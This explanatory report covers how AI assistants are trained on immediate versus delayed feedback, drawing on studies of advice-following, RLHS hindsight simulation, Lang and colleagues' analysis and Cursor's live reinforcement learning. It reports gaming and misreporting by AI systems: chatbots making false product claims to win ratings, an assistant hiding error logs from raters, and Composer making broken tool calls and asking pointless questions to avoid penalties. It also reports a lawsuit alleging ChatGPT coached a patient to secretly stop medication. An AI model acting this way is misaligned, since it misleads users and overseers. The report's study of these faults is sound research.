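The published examples make the result harder to interpret. In one, a parent asks whether to let a screaming three-year-old watch ten more minutes of television. Both answers tell the parent to keep the television off, so they would probably have led to much the same outcome. The reward model scored the answer that only gave instructions at 1.25 and the one that added that the parent knew the child best at 0.56. Sharma and colleagues' grader counted the first answer as disempowering, though a parent with a screaming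 child may reasonably want instructions.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was noisy and sometimes gave near-identical advice different grades. A grader that reads only the text has to predict what an answer will lead to, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

### What happened after people took the advice

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either a personal problem (health, work or relationships) or, in the control group, hobbies. Everyone rated the conversation immediately, and about 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

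By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice had larger consequences, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed it.

People who discussed a problem and received advice did not feel better afterwards than those who chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, the advice group scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so any benefit over chatting about hobbies was probably very small.

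Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. The participants mostly had everyday problems, and a filter removed potentially harmful answers before anyone saw them. The result is therefore weak evidence about people in a crisis, or about whether technical advice was correct. Advice about a career, for example, may also have benefits other than better well-being.

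The experiment shows that a later rating can also easily mislead. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked people to rate in hindsight whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and their well-being had improved more. A company looking only at these users would probably conclude that its advice worked.

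But people who had followed advice about their hobbies gave almost the same extra point, 0.98 compared with 1.00. Their well-being had improved too. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. They may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Late signals need a comparison group for the same reason that follow-on exam results need random assignment.

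The immediate ratings were of limited use in predicting who would follow the advice. Participants rated how concrete, safe, valuable and surprising the advice was, and whether they meant to follow it. When Luettgau and colleagues put all the ratings into one statistical model, only surprise and the intention to follow the advice predicted who later did so. A high rating for value may still have mattered by strengthening that intention. In a later exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, though the overall measure of sycophancy showed no clear relation. If the link with flattery holds up, a flattering chatbot would be more dangerous than we would expect from its ratings, because more people would act on its mistakes.

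Ratings can also change as a person gets used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some had a version that remembered earlier conversations, some had one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest had one with no personal information. Repeated use had more effect than the version on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. A rating on the fifth day may therefore partly measure familiarity. In September 2026, the researchers wrote that consequences outside the conversation remained "largely unexamined".

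Late consequences are clearer in education, because a teacher can take the chatbot away and set an exam. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and others without AI. Both chatbot groups did better during practice than the group without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam taken without help, and those who had used the hint-giving version did about the same.

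Practice scores can mislead a company in the same way as ratings. Judged by practice alone, the ordinary chatbot was a good tutor. The exam came soon after the practice, so a company can sometimes get a late signal without a long wait, as long as it tests what students can do without the help, much like Chicago's retests under tighter control.

### Lawsuits as the counterpart of malpractice claims

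A few families have gone to court over what happened after conversations with AI. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the product. Other families have sued over killings in which they say ChatGPT played a part. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI.

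The case closest to medical malpractice is that of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI that October for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a plan for her to stop her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports her neurologist's view that such advice would have amounted to malpractice.

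No court had ruled on the Wan family's allegations by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not answered them in court. Their suit joined coordinated product liability claims over GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT does not replace medical care.

Lawyers can trace an AI conversation more easily than one in a doctor's office, because the user's account may contain every word. In Wan's chat history, journalists counted at least 158 times she expressed concern about reducing the drug. Lawyers can see which answers she received, but the court will still have to decide whether they caused her death.

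The claim came too late to change the model that gave the advice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan is thought to have died and more than eight months before her parents sued. A large award could still make the company more careful with later models. It could also lead the company to make chatbots that refuse harmless questions about health, as a form of defensive medicine.

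Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often chatbots cause harm. The Harvard researchers estimated how often a negligent injury leads to a malpractice claim, but no similar estimate exists for chatbots. A family may sue over a death, but someone who lost a friend by sending a message a chatbot wrote will probably never see a lawyer.

### AI ratings under the five conditions

The table applies the conditions from the start of the report to thumbs ratings and to the two late signals that have reached AI companies from outside. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

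| Condition | Thumbs ratings | Complaints about GPT-4o | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client finds out | Fails for most personal advice | Holds for flattery, seldom for the results of advice | Holds in part: mainly for severe harm |
| Someone can trace the outcome to the act | Fails: the company seldom sees an outcome | Holds in part: to the model, not to an answer | Holds in part: the words survive, but their effect is disputed |
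| The outcome costs the person responsible | Holds in part: the click affects training, but later regret usually does not | Holds: OpenAI had to withdraw the model | Uncertain until courts rule or companies settle |
| The signal arrives in time | Holds in part: the click is fast, but the user's discovery is not | Holds: within days | Fails for the model that gave the advice |
| The signal measures what matters | Holds in part: for clarity and visible errors | Holds in part: for a fault that many people notice | Holds in part: for grave harm, not everyday mistakes |

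Thumbs ratings work best when the user sees the answer fail. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code and gets an error knows within seconds that something is wrong and which answer caused it, and can click thumbs-down in the same conversation. That rating is already a late signal, because the programmer used the answer before judging it.

With personal advice, regret can affect training only if the user comes back to express it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of users like a candid answer and 85% like a flattering one, and that 10% of all users like the flattering answer at first but later regret following it. If one in ten of the regretful users returns and changes the rating, approval of the flattering answer falls only to 84%, which is still higher than approval of the candid answer. Half of them would have to return and change their ratings for the two answers to have equal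 approval.

Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret acting on Claude's advice may never return to say so. Users who adopted false beliefs are even harder to detect, because they would leave their rating unchanged or raise it. Asking users to rate the answer again after a month would therefore reveal some of the unreported regret, but not the mistakes that users still believe.

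## Showing raters simulated consequences before they judge

Asking users to rate an answer again after a month is slow. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), avoids this wait by using a language model to simulate what the user does with the advice and how that turns out. The rater sees the simulated outcome before judging the conversation.

An immediate rating can reward a chatbot for raising a shopper's hopes as well as for recommending a good product. If the rater sees an outcome from a source that the chatbot's words cannot affect before judging, raising false hopes won't improve the chatbot's rating, because the rater can see what the shopper got.

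### When the rater cannot see what the AI did

A year earlier, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed a related problem, in which raters see only part of what an AI has already done. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. A rater who sees no message doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

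In an example with invented values, the rater scores an untouched computer at 0, an openly failed installation at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, because a hidden failure is harder to repair. If p is the rater's estimate of the chance that an empty log conceals a failure, a failed installation scores −5 with an honest log and −6p with an empty one. Hiding the error scores higher whenever p is below 5/6, so the incentive to hide it disappears only when the rater is more than 83% sure that an empty log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated the equivalent threshold for their own example, and a small simulated agent switched behaviour exactly where they had predicted.

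A suspicious rater causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the rater assumes the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long logs the rater doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call the first fault "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification".

They also proved that these are the only two ways for ordinary RLHF to go wrong in their model. Call the AI's rule for choosing actions its policy. Let overestimation be the average amount by which a policy's results look better than they are, and underestimation the average amount by which they look worse. Then:

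Apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If the policy that looks best to the rater differs from the policy that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger. It must therefore have higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that RLHF has enough comparisons to learn exactly what looks good to the rater.

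A trainer who knew what the rater believed on seeing each log could correct for those beliefs. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version with this correction found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. But a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the trainer cannot learn from the ratings how much the user would mind the hiding. Outside such small examples, nobody can write down everything a rater believes.

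Lang and colleagues left one case out of their analysis, an AI that manages someone's savings and also reports on how the savings are doing. Advice poses a similar difficulty because the assistant's own words shape what the rater believes. The value of advice also depends on what the user does after the conversation, which Lang and colleagues' model did not cover. Liang and colleagues tried to address both problems by giving the rater more information instead of trying to correct for the rater's beliefs.

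### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the sum of what happens after the conversation, with later steps counting for less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺrₙ

Here r₀ is how good the first step is for the user, N is the number of further steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, like d in the mechanic's calculation. Let s be the state of the world, such as the true resolution of a television. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what the user will do. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect given both. The two values are then:

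Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from what the user believes, b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from what the simulator believes, P(s | w)

The simulator is given w. The user's state of mind affects the foresight value through both what the user will do and what the user believes about the television, but it affects the hindsight value only through what the user will do. A chatbot can still raise the hindsight value by changing the user's mind, as advice is meant to, but only if the new decision turns out better in the simulation.

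Suppose a shopper needs 8K resolution. A suitable television is worth 1 to this shopper, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The cheapest set has no resolution in its listing, and 30% of such sets turn out to have 8K (an invented figure). If the chatbot admits this, the shopper leaves without buying, which is worth 0 on either measure. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K and the shopper is 95% convinced, the values are:

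Foresight value = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

Hindsight value = 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.40

An immediate rating therefore favours the false claim, and a hindsight rating favours the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulator's errors. In the example, a simulator that estimated a 40% chance of 8K would still give the false claim a value of −0.20. But one that estimated an 80% chance would give it a value of 0.60, so training would reward the lie. The chatbot can also learn to steer shoppers towards products that the simulator already overrates.

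The simulator also has to be independent of the chatbot's claims. A language model that has read the claim "this set has 8K" may well simulate an 8K television, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The rater still sees the conversation alongside the outcome, so a charming chatbot might get a somewhat better rating than a blunt one that led to the same purchase.

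### What the theorem proves

Liang and colleagues' theorem concerns how far ahead the rater can see. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, that γ is below 1, and that the rater chooses between two conversations with the probabilities in the reward-model formula given earlier. A further number, β, measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. If D is the full difference in value between the two conversations and the rater sees N steps of what follows, the chance of choosing the first lies between:

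1 / (1 + e^−β(D − E)) and 1 / (1 + e^−β(D + E))

where E = γᴺ⁺¹ × (maximum reward − minimum reward) / (1 − γ)

E is the largest amount by which the unseen future could change the comparison. E shrinks as N grows, so a rater who sees far enough ahead chooses almost as a fully informed rater would. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0.

For instance, if rewards run from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and the true difference is 2, a rater who knew the whole future would choose the better conversation 88% of the time. With N = 0, E is 9, and the theorem allows any rate from about 0.1% to almost 100%. With N = 30, E is about 0.38, and the range narrows to 83–92%.

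The theorem supports a more limited claim than the argument about inflated hopes. It bounds the error from cutting a sum short and assumes that the steps the rater sees are accurate. Its N = 0 rater ignores the later future, whereas the shopper in the foresight definition predicts that future and can be misled about it. The theorem is a good reason to show raters more of what happens, but the case that RLHS removes the reward for deception rests on the simulator's independence and on experiments.

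### From conversation to training

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the steps are:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the customer cannot see the features and in some scenarios cannot see the prices either.
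2. The simulated customer reasons about the conversation and then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The simulator reveals the outcome. Under "partial hindsight", the customer gets limited information, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement. Under "oracle hindsight", the customer gets the full set.
4. The customer compares the service at two stores and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to respond as the preferred store's chatbot did.

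The comparison chatbots learned from customers who picked a store without seeing any outcome.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes, so the ratings in both kinds of training came from an AI instead of people. For each of the three tasks, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs of conversations for training and 1,000 for validation, plus 1,200 examples for testing. They trained some chatbots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a reward model as in standard RLHF, and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot to fit the preferences without a separate reward model.

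To measure how well a customer really did, Liang and colleagues used a simple rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. One of their scenarios has a customer who needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one that qualifies:

| Choice | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's information | True utility |
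|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| No purchase | None | None | 0 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that Option B had 8K and recommended it as the cheapest. The customer bought it, for a score of −1. This score rests on Liang and colleagues' assumption that a product lacks any feature its listing leaves out. A real shop would have to check whether the feature was missing. The RLHS chatbot recommended Option C, for a score of 1.

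### Results with simulated and real shoppers

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO, in the simulated shop. Liang and colleagues rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1, the same range as true utility.

| What the simulated customer saw before judging | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| An outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
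| An outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers very satisfied, even though they would have been much better off buying nothing. Partial hindsight made them less satisfied but led to better purchases. Partial hindsight worked nearly as well when the chatbot's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes, which supports the claim that the simulator need not be very accurate. But the simulation task was easy, because it only required determining whether a listed product met a stated requirement.

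Training on immediate ratings lowered true utility less with DPO, to −0.51, than with PPO. With PPO, the chatbot tries new answers during training and learns from their scores, which probably makes it better at finding answers that please the rater.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether training in the shop changed Llama-3-8B's behaviour elsewhere. On a set of tests for made-up facts, its average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after RLHS. The effect on flattery was smaller. The model's score for shifting its answers to suit a user's stated preferences was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after RLHS.

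To test the chatbots with real people, Liang and colleagues gave 200 online participants in the United States a shopping task each. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the price or the feature they needed, then chose whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

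| Result | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings alone would have given a company no reason to prefer either chatbot. The difference appeared once buyers knew what they had bought. Even so, RLHS customers fell well short of the maximum utility of 1.

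Immediate ratings also correlated significantly with true utility for the RLHS chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). A non-significant result among 100 people does not show that the correlation was zero. If the difference between the chatbots is real, training on immediate ratings made them less useful as a measure of quality, while training on outcomes preserved some of their value.

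The result is less certain than the number of participants makes it look. The 95% interval for the difference in true utility would run from 0.38 to 0.80 if all 200 participants were independent, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. Participants who asked the same chatbot the same question in the same scenario would have read the same reply, so the study is closer to a comparison of ten pairs of scripts. Liang and colleagues do report that RLHS consistently did better across the scenarios. The participants were also spending imaginary money to meet a requirement the researchers had given them.

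### What the simulated customer never learns

One of Liang and colleagues' own examples shows how partial hindsight can fail. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A, at $950, and Option B, at $770, both have adjustable racks. The RLHS chatbot told the customer that only Option A met the requirement, and the customer bought it.

The purchase scores 770 / 950 = 0.81, so the problem is detectable under the rule for true utility. But the simulated customer has a dishwasher with adjustable racks and does not know that Option B would have saved $180. Similarly, the driver who pays for an unnecessary new cooler still leaves with a working car. People who see only what happened to them do not learn what better advice would have changed. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but someone would have to know the result of every option.

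Simulating consequences accurately is possible in a shop with a complete table of features, but much harder with personal advice. If someone asks whether to leave a job, no table lists what the new job would be like, so the simulator would have to invent it. The experiments therefore show that raters judge better when they have correct information about a simple outcome, but they provide very little evidence that a language model can supply such information about a complicated one.

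Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some real situations unfold in many stages, and that people may value the same outcome differently. Anderson and colleagues describe a widely reported case in which a user's speculative late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story. The assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency, while the user's sleep and eating got worse over several days. Simulating one decision after one reply would probably not have revealed this decline, since each reply may have done little harm by itself.

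Hindsight can also reward luck. A chatbot that guesses that an unlisted television has 8K will sometimes be right. According to *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, methods that learn only from results treat two attempts with the same result identically, even if one agent knew what it was doing and the other was unjustifiably confident. Simulating many outcomes would expose a chatbot whose guesses are often wrong, but it would not teach the chatbot to tell the customer when it is guessing.

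The experiments also used models that were small even when the paper first appeared. Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as models get better at predicting outcomes. But a more capable chatbot would also be better at finding the products or decisions that its simulator overrates, so using larger models could make RLHS work better or worse.

### Can a language model stand in for the customer?

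Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with real ones in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The model chose the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging for simple shopping tasks, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. Comparing the model's store choices only with the majority's also leaves out how much the 30 people disagreed.

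Other research suggests that users are hard to simulate accurately. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) warns that language models' tendency to please users makes them worse at imitating people, and cites evidence that GPT-4 tends to be more trusting than humans. An overly trusting simulated customer would believe more of a chatbot's false claims than a real customer would. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, treats human users as a separate and harder problem because they are unpredictable and often don't fully state what they want.

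Training a model specifically to imitate people can create a new problem, because the model may learn to game the judge that scores it. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that some of its models learned tricks aimed at their AI judge, and it added a detector to penalise this. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator when its replies are hard to distinguish from a real user's, and human judges also found the results more lifelike. But the paper warns that such a simulator may learn to exploit its AI judge's blind spots.

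The best way to check a simulation is to compare it with what real people did. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user can seem reasonable and still leave out what the simulator needs to reproduce that user's behaviour. Its method simulates the user, compares the result with the real conversation, and revises the description to correct the differences. RLHS would similarly need to compare simulated outcomes with real ones, so it would still have to collect some data on what users do later.

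### Harms that the simulator does not foresee

A simulated rater can object only to consequences that appear in the simulation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried to include effects on society. A language model takes a question and a draft answer and lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether the event would take days, months or years.

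The model then identifies groups the most important events would affect, such as small business owners, and describes the concerns each group might have. The assistant uses this feedback to revise its answer. Sun and colleagues can also train the assistant to prefer its revised answers, so it doesn't need to run the simulation every time.

They report an improvement of more than 20% on a new set of 100 prompts that seem harmless but could lead to indirect harm. The benefit varied across existing safety tests. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the revised answers beat those from three other methods 99% of the time on one test, but only 50 to 55% of the time on another, where they lost about 40% of the comparisons.

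These results do not show that the simulation predicted real harm, because nobody acted on the answers. A language model wrote the 100 prompts, which people then checked, so the test mostly contains harms that a language model can generate. The search stops once every new event looks unlikely, which saves time but could miss a rare disaster or a common harm that the model wrongly rates as unlikely. Waiting for real consequences might reveal either, though possibly too late to protect the first users.

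### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Liang and colleagues presented an early version of RLHS at a workshop in 2024 and published the final version in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a peer-reviewed collection. So far, no one appears to have published an independent replication or an account of a company using the method to train a large commercial assistant.

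*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by members of the same team, studies the fault that RLHS is meant to correct. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech without regard for whether it is true. The paper reports that RLHF made this indifference to truth significantly worse, based on tests that included the shopping data and a new set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant. This is further evidence for Liang and colleagues' diagnosis, though the two papers share some authors and data.

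Later work often uses "hindsight" in a different sense. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), an AI agent acts, and a teacher model is given the real consequence and reassesses the action. Training then moves the agent towards the teacher's judgement. No person or simulated customer gives a rating. The method suits tasks such as operating software, where the consequence is available almost at once.

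The wider argument for judging AI by its later effects has gained support. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's judgements repeatedly, because they learn some of what they need to know only after following the AI's advice. But *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes current training methods as relying heavily on real-time judgements of individual responses.

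## Training on what users do hours or weeks later

A company can also record what its users do instead of simulating it. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a bug in how her program handles dates. She accepts the change after a few seconds. Ten minutes later she may complain that it has broken something else. By the next morning she may have deleted it, or the change may look fine until the program fails on the last day of the month.

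To train on any of these events, the company has to decide which outcome to record and how long to wait for it. It then has to identify which answer was responsible and turn the outcome into a score that training can increase. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually detailed account of how it does this.

### What Cursor records

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how they train the company's coding model, Composer, on live use. Composer edits files and runs commands for the user. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding projects, but the researchers find a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. So they also train on real users' responses, in a repeating cycle:

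1. The editor records how users respond to the current version's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become worse in some unexpected way.
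5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour of Composer suggesting it, while the version that produced the edit is still in use.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
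| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time for a response | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but it is hard to judge how much users gained. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates, the number of users or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count. If the changes are relative and 10% of users had complained before, about 9.7% would complain afterwards. Faster responses might also have reduced complaints without any improvement in the code. And since Cursor trains on users' responses, the test probably used measures close to those that training had rewarded, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4o with thumbs ratings.

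Both quality measures still have an advantage over a thumbs-up because the user has often tried the work by then. A programmer keeps or deletes an edit for the sake of her program, without meaning to rate anyone. But she may delete a good edit because her plans changed, or keep a bad one she never read.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor had already trained a simpler model, Tab, on live use. Tab suggests the next change as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a chance p of accepting, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

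0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when a suggestion has a lower chance of success. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer bad ones.

A score of zero for doing nothing suits Tab, because the user loses little when it makes no suggestion. Composer learned to exploit similar gaps in its reward.

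The first involved tool calls, which are Composer's requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. Trying the task has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call keeps the example out of training. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. They do not say how they first noticed the problem.

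The other loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. But under this reward, asking another question was never worse than risking an edit, and Composer began to edit much less often. Jackson and colleagues noticed the drop because they were monitoring how often it edited, and they changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. They have not published the new formula.

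Cursor's staff argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. They say this turns each exploit into a bug report. This is plausible when an assistant keeps asking pointless questions, but less so when it writes code with a hidden security flaw, which could stay in a codebase for years and count as a success the whole time. Both of Composer's exploits also kept failures out of the reward, so the staff had to look beyond the reward to discover the cheating.

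### The cost of waiting

Cursor would learn more about the date bug from a 30-day outcome than from an hour's feedback. But at one version every five hours, the outcome would arrive 144 versions later.

The delay matters because, as Jain explains, calculating each update requires actions from the model being trained. After an update, the old data reflect what the previous version would have done.

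Trainers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old answers that the new model is more likely to write. But these weights can become extreme when answers are long. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 100-token answer, it is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely to write the whole answer. A few old answers can then dominate the calculation. Jackson and colleagues say that live rewards are already noisy enough to require large batches of data, and that training on an older version's data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

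The late outcome still has some value, because if the date fix failed, it was a bad fix whichever version wrote it. A company could train a reward model on thousands of such cases, but that model would have to score answers from a version whose habits, and the loopholes it exploits, might be quite different.

Cursor could also release new versions less often. If it released one a month, it would get 30-day outcomes for a model still in use, but each fault would affect users for longer.

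Jackson and colleagues expect feedback from their own users to slow down anyway. As coding assistants take on longer tasks, users may return only every few hours. The company will get fewer responses, but each will be about a finished piece of work, which is easier to judge than a single edit.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Longer tasks also make attribution harder. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training runs that last hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in one reward. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final score. A poor final score also doesn't show which step to change.

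For Composer 2.5, the company added feedback at the point where the model makes a mistake. It inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probability of each possible next token. It then trains the model to move its probabilities toward the hinted ones at that step without seeing the hint. It still uses a reward for the whole task.

This works if a person or an automatic check can identify the faulty step. An error message does so immediately. When the date bug appears three weeks later, the programmer can often find the responsible line and use the project's version history to see which edit introduced it. But other people and dozens of later versions of Composer may have changed the same file since. When someone regrets leaving a job, there is no similar record to check.

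### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Instead of waiting 30 days for every version, a company can use past cases to learn which early signs predict the 30-day outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the conditions under which this gives the right answer. Their method combines several early measurements into one prediction:

1. Take older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome.
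2. Use them to estimate the expected late outcome for each combination of early measurements and background characteristics.
3. Run a new experiment and collect only the early measurements.
4. Calculate the predicted late outcome for each participant, and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups.

The prediction is the surrogate index. In an invented example, a company wants to know what share of edits still work after 30 days. Its records show that an edit that survives the first day is 50 percentage points more likely to work at 30 days, and that a complaint lowers the chance by 30 points. In a randomised test, a new version raises first-day survival by 4 points and reduces complaints by 2 points. The predicted effect is:

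0.5 × 4 + (−0.3) × (−2) = 2.6 percentage points

The method requires three assumptions. First, the people in the experiment who get the change must be comparable to those who don't, which random assignment ensures. Second, the change must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements (surrogacy). Third, the relation between early and late results must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues point out that the two datasets alone cannot test these assumptions, because neither contains both the change and the late outcome.

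They therefore tested the method on a case where they already knew the long-term result. GAIN was a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Riverside County had randomly assigned 5,445 people to the programme or a control group. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and used data from 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. Over nine years, the programme had actually raised Riverside's average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

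| Early results used | Average effect so far, in points | Prediction from the surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the average after 18 months was nearly twice the true long-term figure. The index was already close to the true figure at that point, seven and a half years before the full results. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more emphasis on training, so the index also worked for somewhat different programmes.

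But with only three months of data, the index was badly wrong. Athey and colleagues could tell that 18 months was enough because they had the nine-year results. They propose building a library of indices that researchers have checked this way, for later studies to reuse. No such library exists for the consequences of AI advice.

### Why training can break the prediction

Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with online advertising. When advertisements are informative, people who click on them are often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who aren't interested, so a prediction based on the earlier relation between clicks and purchases overestimates sales. Using time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks reduces the error, and they suggest that using several tests can similarly reduce teaching to one test.

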